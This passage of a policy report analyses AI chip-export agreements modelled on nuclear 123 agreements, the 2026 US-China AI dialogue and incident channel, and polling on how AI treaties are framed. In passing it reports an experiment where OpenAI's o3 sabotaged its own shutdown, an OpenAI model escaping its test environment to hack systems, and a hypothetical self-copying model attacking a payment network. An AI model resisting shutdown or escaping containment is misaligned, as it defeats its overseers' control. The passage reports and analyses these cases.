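| Permanent safeguards on transfers | Tracking and inspection of exported chips for as long as they work | Fairly small, since chips are physical objects that inspectors can count |
| IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material | Inspection of every large data centre in the country, including those with non-American chips | No AI inspectorate exists, and other suppliers may object |
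| No military use | No use for weapons or cyberattacks | The same chips can do civilian and military work on the same day |
| Right to demand transfers back | Right to recover chips or cut off support for them | The buyer keeps copies of any model it has already trained |
| Consent to pass transfers on | Consent to resell chips or rent them out remotely | A foreign customer can rent computing power through a front company |
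| Consent to enrich or reprocess | Consent to training runs above a set size | The limit must fall as algorithms improve |
| Same rules for material produced | Same rules for models trained on the chips | Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them |

The last row matters most, because uranium enriched with American equipment stays in one place where inspectors can weigh it, while a model trained on American chips can be carried out of the country on a hard drive. Demanding the chips back would not undo that. An AI statute would therefore have to rely more on conditions that apply before training starts, such as security standards for model weights and advance approval of large runs.

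The law would also need a threshold. Suppose it required an agreement before any country could import more than 50,000 advanced chips a year, and Brazil wanted 200,000. The State and Commerce departments would negotiate terms with Brazil. An agency able to test AI models would write the equivalent of the proliferation assessment, covering who would use the chips, how Brazil would protect them, and whether its regulators could detect a prohibited training run. Commerce would license individual shipments only after Congress had reviewed the agreement. A duty to report serious AI incidents would be easy to include in the terms, because Brazil would have a strong reason to accept it.

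Congress would have to name the reviewing committees. In the Senate, it could copy section 123 and choose Foreign Relations, or choose Banking, which handles export controls. Once the statute named a committee, an agreement would go there whether it was presented as trade or as security.

The harder choice is whether an agreement should take effect if Congress does nothing. Letting it do so, as with ordinary 123 agreements, would allow the president to act quickly but make agreements very difficult to stop. Requiring a vote of approval every time would give Congress real control but might leave friendly countries waiting for years. Section 123's combination of the two seems sensible, provided that Congress puts the most important conditions on the main list. The Saudi case shows what happens when those conditions are left off. Congress should also require the administration to publish side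 letters, with narrow exceptions for secrets, since members can't easily debate terms that the public may not see.

### How long the leverage would last

A system like this works only if buyers want American technology enough to accept the conditions. The UAE gave up enrichment in 2009. A South Korean company later built its reactors, but the design relied on American technology, so the project still needed US cooperation. Saudi Arabia had more alternatives. By July 2024, its approved bidders for two large reactors were all from China, France, South Korea or Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*.

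Supporters of the Saudi deal argued that if Washington refused, Russia or China would make a deal with weaker safeguards. This is plausible for reactors but less so for enrichment. Neither country had supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and Russia prefers to sell customers fuel for the life of a reactor. Washington may have conceded more than the competition required, although Saudi Arabia had refused stricter terms for more than a decade and might have kept refusing.

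A concession to one country can also lead others to ask for the same. The UAE may seek to renegotiate its own agreement if a neighbour gets better terms. Suppliers have tried to prevent this through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member states agreed in 2011 to make the Additional Protocol, or a regional equivalent, a condition for exporting enrichment technology. But the group's guidelines are non-binding, and the Arms Control Association argues that the Saudi deal departs from them.

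The United States has a stronger position in AI chips than in reactors. American companies design the leading chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, but American export rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a buyer that broke its promises could lose access to the next generation. A reactor can run for decades, and its owner can often find another source of fuel. AI agreements should therefore last much less time than the 30-year Saudi agreement, with new terms for each generation of chips.

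This advantage depends on rivals staying behind. Huawei and other Chinese companies already make AI chips. If their chips were half as fast but came with no inspections, a Gulf government with cheap electricity and plenty of money might buy twice as many. China would need to produce enough chips to export them in large numbers, but strict American conditions would give it more reason to try, and give buyers more reason to help pay for it. Washington could coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control other parts of the supply chain. That could delay large-scale Chinese exports but not prevent them, because China would be outside the group.

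The model is therefore most promising for countries that want large data centres but can't make advanced chips, such as the Gulf states, India and Brazil. It is much less suited to an agreement with China. The United States has little access to offer because it is trying to keep its best chips out of China, and China is investing heavily so that it won't need them.

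## The 2026 talks between the United States and China on AI

The United States and China exchanged several promises on AI in 2026, even though Washington was trying to keep its best chips out of China. The promises came out of three summits between President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and none of them limits what either country may build. They span more than one policy field. The Treasury led the American side and discussed AI alongside tariffs, but the results include a crisis channel and an understanding about military decisions.

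### From Geneva to Beijing

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI at a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a fairly positive meeting that produced no joint statement or projects. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American limits on chip exports.

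Biden and Xi got further that November in Lima, where they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that each government wanted to keep humans in charge for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and that they bargained only over the timing and setting of the announcement.

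Official AI talks then lapsed. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls it "remarkable" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the gap lasted more than two years. MacCarthy and Schonander date the revival of talks to April 7, 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. It gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their systems first, but included no Chinese institutions and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

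Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Trump was more doubtful, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard for competitors to agree on them. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to an official dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet formally announced one.

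### The September summit

Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during their regular economic and trade consultations.

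At the White House on September 24, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Late the next night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue's next exchange was due by November. The fact sheet said both leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, Trump's preferred term.

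China's list of results, published by Xinhua, contains nearly the same two promises but calls the technology AI throughout. When reporters asked about the difference, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China "respects" the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

The two governments attached different labels to nearly identical promises, and so far the difference has had no visible effect. It could cause trouble if they never define an incident. If a simple image recognition program led a Chinese drone to fire on a fishing boat, that would clearly be an "AI incident", but an American official could argue that nothing superintelligent was involved. The argument would be weak, since the White House uses the new term in place of the old one, but a government that wanted to avoid giving notice might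 make it anyway.

AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. A plan for each country to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods was fifth, and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta was eighth. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

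*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some observers compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". A closer parallel might be the 1971 American-Soviet agreement to give notice of unexplained nuclear incidents. But that agreement specified what kind of event required notice, and Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which AI incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

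### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also discussed tariff cuts, Chinese purchases of American farm goods and a new board on investment.

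Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a regional economic summit. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasises the two leaders' disagreement and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation.

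The most specific news came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
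- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version is much broader than the other two. A warship's defences may have only a few seconds to choose which of twenty incoming drones to shoot first. The first version would require a person to take part in that choice because it is a military decision, while the other two would leave it to the software because it is not a major operation. The word "involved" is also vague. It could mean that an officer approves each target, that an officer switches the system on in the morning, or that someone can switch it off.

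It is also unclear how far China shares Bessent's account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but doesn't mention an understanding on military decisions. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), more than a week after the meeting neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

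| Promise | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Military use of AI | Humans must be involved in at least major military action | A general call to keep AI under human control |

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

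### Legal form and notice to Congress

These commitments all appear to be non-binding. Nobody can tell whether a government has kept a promise to "exchange views", and the two governments promised an incident channel without naming an office, deadline or threshold. They don't seem to have published a joint text. Each issued its own account of the September summit, and the public evidence for the Shenzhen understanding comes mostly from one television interview.

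It is unclear whether the State Department reported any of this to Congress. The department may not have had to, because the reporting law usually exempts general accounts of senior officials' meetings if the executive branch publishes them within 30 days. The White House published its September fact sheet on the last night of Xi's visit.

If diplomats signed a more detailed document, such as a protocol setting out who answers the channel and what a warning must contain, it would be harder to exempt from reporting to Congress. But the exemption for defence instruments could cover the planned military memorandum on crisis communication. One of two similar crisis measures from the same summit could therefore be reported to Congress and the other not, because different departments signed them.

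The chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can ask for the text of a non-binding understanding, and both chairs will be Democrats from January 2027. If nobody wrote the Shenzhen understanding down, there is no text to send, but the committees could still question Bessent about it at a hearing.

The understanding also falls outside the 1961 rule on limiting American arms, because the rule covers only obligations and the understanding is not binding. Even a binding version might fall outside the rule, since a promise to keep an officer involved in major operations restricts conduct, much as the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea did, without removing any weapon. A binding promise not to field fully autonomous weapons could fall under the rule, because it could deprive the armed forces of a whole class of arms.

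### Who speaks for the United States

At the Geneva meeting in 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. They treated AI as a matter of national security and technical risk, and sent technical experts under a White House official. China's foreign ministry led for Beijing through its department for North America and Oceania, and the ministries that usually handle AI played supporting roles. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had once seen climate talks. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade.

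In 2026 at least four parts of the American government had an interest in the talks. The Treasury, under Bessent, led the dialogue. The Commerce Department controlled chip exports, and Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how strict the export limits should be, though he later played down the disagreement. The Pentagon had its own memorandum to negotiate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, sought to limit the scope of the talks, writing after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

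The Treasury's influence is fairly easy to see. In May, Bessent described the goal as the most innovation with the highest level of safety, and emphasised that American companies were cooperating with the government voluntarily. A dialogue led by the Pentagon would probably have spent more time on how to define autonomous weapons, and one led by government testing laboratories more time on how to measure a model's abilities. This is partly guesswork, because the 2024 and 2026 talks also took place under different presidents.

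Before the Beijing summit, R Street, a free-market think tank, objected to the choice of the Treasury. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the Treasury is suited to tariffs and currencies but "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". R Street worried that finance officials, wanting something to show for a summit, would agree to binding commitments or numerical targets.

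The promises of 2026 contain no numbers, and their vagueness has become a bigger problem than excessive ambition. The complaint about expertise is more convincing. A Treasury official can announce that humans will take part in military decisions, but only the president and the Pentagon can order it.

The Treasury also had an advantage, because Bessent was already meeting senior Chinese officials regularly about trade. A separate delegation of AI experts would have known more but might have waited months for a meeting. The obvious compromise is for Bessent to keep meeting senior officials while technical staff do most of the talking. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend something similar. They mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, and urge Washington to send someone of equal rank as well as its experts.

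### What the talks should aim for

American analysts disagree about whether the talks should lead to any limits on AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, as MacCarthy and Schonander quote him. He would keep export controls off the agenda and argues that the United States could tighten them further while still cooperating with China on safety.

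Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, doesn't expect arms control but thinks the two governments could set up a crisis management mechanism. Under it, they would define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological risks and model theft.

MacCarthy and Schonander think both of these proposals are too ambitious for now. They would have technical experts from the two governments meet often and share how they test models and reduce risks. The first topics would be cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. Each government would adopt a safety measure because it finds the measure useful, not in exchange for the other's cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They would leave red lines until the two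 sides trust each other more.

R Street supports talks but not a signed agreement. It wants the two governments to identify shared concerns, set up crisis channels and move toward consensus on military AI. By November they had made at least some progress on all three, so the result is closer to R Street's advice than to McGuire's, even with the Treasury in charge.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject limits on AI altogether. Dodge studies security policy at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue that no treaty could verify such limits, that China would cheat while the United States complied, and that Washington should use its control over chips and chipmaking tools to hold China back.

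Much of this dispute is about constraints that nobody has agreed to, such as a cap on AI training. The objections to a cap don't apply to a hotline between the two governments. But both supporters and opponents think talks could eventually lead to limits, so it still matters whether the objections are right.

### Whether anyone could verify a limit

Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and design a protein without any change that an inspector could see. In their view, nobody can usefully cap computing time, model weights, engineers or electricity. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument. R Street similarly argues that the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, indicates little about what the model can do, and that AI has no equivalent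 of the tonnage limits in naval treaties.

Promises about how AI will be used are hard to check, because an inspector who walks through a data centre can't tell whether a model will be used to help doctors or hackers the next day. Some other promises governments could make about AI would be much easier to check.

| Promise | How the other government could check | What a cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|
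| Report serious incidents | Compare the reports with leaks and its own intelligence | Less embarrassment, and sometimes secrecy about a weakness |
| Test openly released models for dangerous abilities first | Download the model and repeat the tests | An earlier release |
| Keep humans involved in major military action | Hardly at all, since software settings and orders are secret | Possibly faster decisions in battle |
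| Stay under a cap on training | Count chips, inspect data centres and watch electricity use | A more capable model than its rival's |

The second promise would be the kind of real constraint McGuire seems to have in mind, and fairly easy to verify. Almost all Chinese models are openly available, so American researchers could download one and test whether it gives useful instructions for making a pathogen. They might miss a dangerous ability, and they would learn nothing about models that China kept secret. The main obstacle would be political. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would treat pressure over its open models as an attempt to make its companies less competitive.

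Dodge and Hochberg argue most effectively against the promise to cap training, but their alternative has a related weakness. They want strict controls on chips, including those that Chinese customers rent remotely, and enforcing these controls also requires knowing where the chips are and who uses them. They describe how badly governments track chips now, citing Singapore's charges against three men in a case about servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a review of public documents that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If governments could track chips well enough to enforce export controls, they would have part of what they need to verify a cap.

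A cap would be harder to enforce than export controls. Export controls can do some good even if they leak, because every chip that a smuggler fails to deliver slows the buyer down, but a cap could fail because of one large hidden data centre. American officials can also ask Singapore for help with export controls, while a cap would require them to look inside China and find chips that Chinese companies made themselves.

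R Street uses the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as its historical example of secret cheating. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. But the convention had no inspection system, so the Soviet violation is strong evidence against relying on trust and much weaker evidence against agreements with inspections. The United States had also renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, so it would probably have had no programme in the 1970s even without the treaty.

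The Shenzhen understanding would do worst on this test. Neither government can check whether a person takes part in the other's military decisions. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was equally hard to verify, but a government has little reason to let software start a nuclear war. In a conventional battle, a commander who expects the enemy's drones to react in half a second has a strong reason to let software decide. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", a claim that is more believable for nuclear weapons than for drones.

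### Who would gain from a limit

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that American companies would obey a treaty because American courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They add that China gains whenever everyone else slows down, because it is behind in models and chips.

Congress could partly solve the first problem. The law applying a treaty to American companies could suspend the limits if the president found that China was cheating. This would help only against violations that American intelligence agencies discovered, and it would not give American companies back the time they had lost.

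If the largest American training run used ten units of computation and the largest Chinese run used three, a shared cap of ten would let China more than triple the size of its largest run while the United States could not increase its own. A shared cap of three would immediately eliminate the American lead.

Treaties can set unequal limits, however. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which R Street cites as a warning, allowed Japan only three fifths of the American tonnage in battleships. The United States formally kept its lead until Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. R Street argues that by then the other navies had organised around limits that Japan no longer accepted. That is a real drawback, but Japan at least warned them by withdrawing openly. An AI treaty could similarly let the United States train larger models than China, though it is hard to imagine Xi signing it.

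The value of a lead also depends on which danger the United States faces. A better model would help it in a cyber conflict with China, but would not help if the model itself got out of its developer's control. Dodge and Hochberg take that possibility seriously, citing a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that the United States should go "as quickly as possible", which addresses the threat from China but not the risk of losing control of a model.

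Their policy is also temporary. They cite estimates that Western control of the key technologies will last five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it last ten. After that, Washington would face the same rival with less to bargain with. This is a reason to explore limits while the lead lasts, but it doesn't show that a good agreement is available.

These arguments are weak objections to the dialogue in its current form. American officials can describe how they test a model without slowing any company down. The incident channel is useful mainly for accidents and criminal attacks. No government would use it to report an operation like the one Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's software to automate most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets.

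### What the mixed framing gained

AI was on the schedule of every summit in 2026 because it had been put on the trade agenda. The promises were vague, so neither president had to give anything up and Congress had nothing to vote on. Trump could agree to an AI safety dialogue while saying publicly that he would not allow strong regulation, and Xi could present the same dialogue as part of a steadier relationship. The framing probably doesn't fully explain the talks, because alarm over Mythos had also given both governments a reason to talk.

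The talks also continued after the new chip restrictions in November. This is only weak evidence for McGuire's view that export controls and safety cooperation can coexist, since China gives up very little if it keeps attending meetings.

Tariffs could be a harder test. The planned cuts and the future of the tariff truce both appear to depend on the December meeting in Miami. Washington suspended its technology deal with Britain, a close ally, over unrelated trade demands, and it could do the same with China. Beijing could too, and it has often complained about American trade and chip policy at the same meetings where it discusses AI. An emergency channel should keep working when the two governments are angry with each other, so they would be wise to agree in writing that neither side may suspend it over a trade dispute.

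They would also have to decide how the channel works. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Suppose an American company discovers that one of its models has copied itself onto servers in Shanghai and is attacking a payment network there. The September promises do not require the company to tell the government. If it does, someone has to decide whether this is an incident. The Treasury could claim that decision because it knows payment networks, the Pentagon because it would worry about revealing a weakness, and the Commerce Department because a technical explanation to China might need an export licence. Meanwhile, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from an American model and have to guess whether anyone had ordered it.

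## How voters and senators react to each framing

The promises the United States and China made in 2026 did not need a vote in Congress, but a binding limit on AI almost certainly would. Research on how senators and voters respond to agreements with a rival is mostly about the reputation of the president who signs them, and much less about how the agreements are labeled.

### Hawks, doves and the price of a treaty

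Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so when he visited Beijing in 1972, few Americans could believe he was soft on it. This is why people say that only Nixon could go to China. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) argues that a more dovish president could have gone too, but would have had to give up more politically. The paper supports this with a mathematical model and a comparison of four arms control agreements.

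In the model, each politician weighs the cost of the armed forces against the advantage they bring over a rival:

payoff = (1 − *d*) + *g* × *d* / (*d* + *f*)

Here *d* is the share of its resources that the United States spends on its military, *f* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician values an advantage over the rival. Hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one.

Suppose the United States spends 20 percent and the rival 10 percent. A dove with a *g* of 0.4 would get the highest payoff by cutting American spending to 10 percent, even if the rival cut nothing. A hawk with a *g* of 0.9 would keep it at 20 percent.

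Most senators know less than the president about whether the rival will keep its word. If a hawkish president brings them a treaty with deep cuts, they can infer that the rival is probably trustworthy, since a hawk would not have signed otherwise. They can't infer this from a dovish president's signature, because a dove would have wanted the cuts anyway.

A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who specialises in defence and has the same information as the president. This works even if everyone knows that the president made a concession to get the endorsement. The senator would demand a much larger concession to support an unsafe treaty, so a modest one suggests that the treaty is safe. The concession is usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover.

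The four cases fit this fairly well. Nixon and George W. Bush easily won approval for their agreements. Jimmy Carter came close to trading higher defence spending for approval of the SALT II treaty, until a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous and the concessions needed for approval too large. Barack Obama won approval for the New START treaty in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Four cases is a small sample, and the agreements differed in content as well as in who signed them.

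Survey experiments can better isolate the effect of reputation. Mattes and Weeks (2019) ran a series of them in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* and found that hawkish leaders are better placed at home than doves to begin reconciling with a foreign enemy. However, *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which hawks sometimes reject deals that would benefit both countries, because they expect better terms after an election. In extreme cases, they accept worse deals than a dove would.

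The reputation of a treaty's advocates may matter more than its label because senators can easily check the label against the text. If a treaty is presented as scientific but caps military training runs, senators can read the cap for themselves. But the text doesn't show whether China intends to comply, so they have to judge that partly by who is assuring them it will.

President Donald Trump has something like a hawk's reputation on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 55 percent thought he put innovation before safety, while 13 percent thought the opposite. Among Republicans, the figures were 42 and 28 percent. A safety agreement from Trump would therefore surprise many voters, which should help them believe that he thought it necessary. This advantage could fade if he kept making such agreements.

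### What the AI polls compare

No published experiment seems to have tested how people react to the same AI agreement when it is called arms control, trade or science. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by showing 3,000 Americans an identical promise to report AI incidents under one of the three labels, chosen at random. With 1,000 people per label, a difference of more than about four points would be unlikely to be due to chance. Among Republicans alone, the difference would have to be about eight points.

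Labels can change how people answer some poll questions. YouGov found in a 2026 experiment that using the words "hawk" and "dove" in a question affected how some Americans described their views on military force. But most AI polls vary the policy they describe along with the wording, so they can't show the effect of the wording alone.

The large experiment closest to this question is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

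Across the seven countries, putting safety first raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points. The preference for international rules was about a quarter as large, and Americans showed no clear preference. People favoured international rules more strongly for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing. This is some evidence that a security framing suits an international agreement, but the result combines all seven countries, and it compares different uses of AI as well as different framings.

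The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters that asked about oversight in many different ways. Some of the measures show how the parties differ:

| Measure | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| National-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% |
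| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for developers | 65% | 71% |
| Government-led safety standards | 67% | 61% |
| International coordination on standards | 55% | 49% |

Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to the measures about security. But the poll included only about 339 Republicans, so gaps of around six points could easily be chance. The table is also weaker evidence for a security framing than it first appears. The two questions about testing are the closest thing in it to a change of label, and Republicans liked "safety" testing slightly more than "national-security" testing. The security wording may mainly have put off Democrats. (The questions differed in other ways too, since only one described the testing as mandatory.)

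A weapons treaty can win support from voters in both parties. CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Afterwards, 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats supported the treaty. Overall support was 74 percent, down from 81 percent in 2024. Republican voters evidently don't reject arms control on principle, although a ban on autonomous weapons may be much easier to support than a limit on civilian AI.

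Nobody seems to have asked Americans about an AI trade agreement or a scientific agreement on AI. The closest questions on the economic side are about competition with China, and the answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. But when a Politico poll in September asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, Americans were split, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Still, in Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, only 13 percent of 2024 Trump voters wanted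 the federal government to leave AI to the market.

A reminder about China can also make people less cautious. In a survey from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project asked about AI policy twice, the second time after raising the possibility that China would become the world leader. Support for developing AI as fast as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent. In the same survey, 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

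A security framing can work against an agreement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they have a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Not every security argument has this effect. Someone who says that China must not win will tend to oppose a shared limit, while someone who says that both countries could lose control of AI, or stumble into a war over it, has a reason to support one. A Brookings Institution survey found that Americans of both parties want to avoid military conflict with China, according to *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (EconoTimes). But Democrats favoured cooperation, while Republicans wanted to keep the American advantage.

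### What Trump's name adds

Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Voters were almost evenly split, but 6 in 10 Democrats wanted coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the country to act independently.

But in a poll of Republican voters at about the same time, 77 percent supported Trump directly negotiating rules on AI with China, according to *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals* (Rocco), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

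Trump's name probably explains part of the difference. But the question also described the deal's purpose as keeping terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which is much easier to support than "coordination". A better test would ask half the sample about a deal negotiated by Trump and the other half about the same deal negotiated by "the president".

Trump's support for an agreement would not guarantee his base's support. He spent much of 2026 improving relations with Xi Jinping, yet 63 percent of Republicans who support his Make America Great Again movement still wanted to limit the growth of China's power, according to a July survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign policy research group. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports that 57 percent of other Republicans, and the same share of the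 whole public, preferred friendly cooperation. A Republican senator who opposed an agreement could still find plenty of support among Trump's most loyal voters.

### Why framing effects shrink in a real debate

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe framing as a matter of emphasis. A voter considering an AI agreement might care about preventing war, protecting jobs and keeping ahead of China. A speech about war gives the first of these more weight without necessarily changing what the voter believes. If an opponent then talks about China, the voter remembers that concern too, and much of the first speech's effect can disappear. In Chong and Druckman's 2007 experiments, opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out, while a strong argument usually beat a weak one even if people heard the weak one more often.

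Polls and experiments that present only one side tend to overstate how much a message can change opinion. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans to test messages about AI's effect on the environment. Those who read the positive message became less supportive of regulation. In a public debate, many of them would also have heard about the electricity data centres use.

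Even without an opponent, messages about AI and China have had mixed results. An experiment from the late 2010s, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, gave some Americans one of three short news articles:

- one in which a security official urged the United States to stay ahead of China;
- one in which Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war;
- one with the same warning from Stephen Hawking, who appealed to the good of all humanity.

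Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering support for more US investment in military AI by 27 percent. None of the articles did much to raise support for cooperation with China. Many people saw no conflict between that cooperation and military investment. An administration could therefore present an AI agreement alongside higher military spending without necessarily confusing its supporters, much as earlier presidents did with arms control.

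Concrete events may persuade people more than labels. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The first script cited warnings from Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. These warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives. The second script replaced them with an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Conservatives then found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

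Some conservative men in the groups worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Conservatives also preferred specific measures, such as a duty to report incidents, to "more regulation". The groups were small, so they can suggest arguments to test but can't show how many voters would accept them.

Party cues reduce framing effects further. A voter who knows that Trump supports an agreement and most Democrats oppose it can form an opinion without reading any of it. Few voters would hear the label on an obscure agreement, even though it might matter more there. A Pew survey that Kreps and colleagues cite found that 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START just before the Senate voted on it.

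Elected officials may also be more partisan than the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that political ideology did not affect whether people supported regulating AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that, among local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023, Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats did. Senators face national party pressure that local officials mostly don't, so polls of voters are a poor guide to how senators would vote.

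### Nuclear treaties and trade votes by party

Presidents presented all the main nuclear agreements with Moscow as arms control, but Republican support for them varied widely. The table covers the main nuclear arms treaties the Senate voted on between 1988 and 2010. The percentages are of senators who voted.

| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
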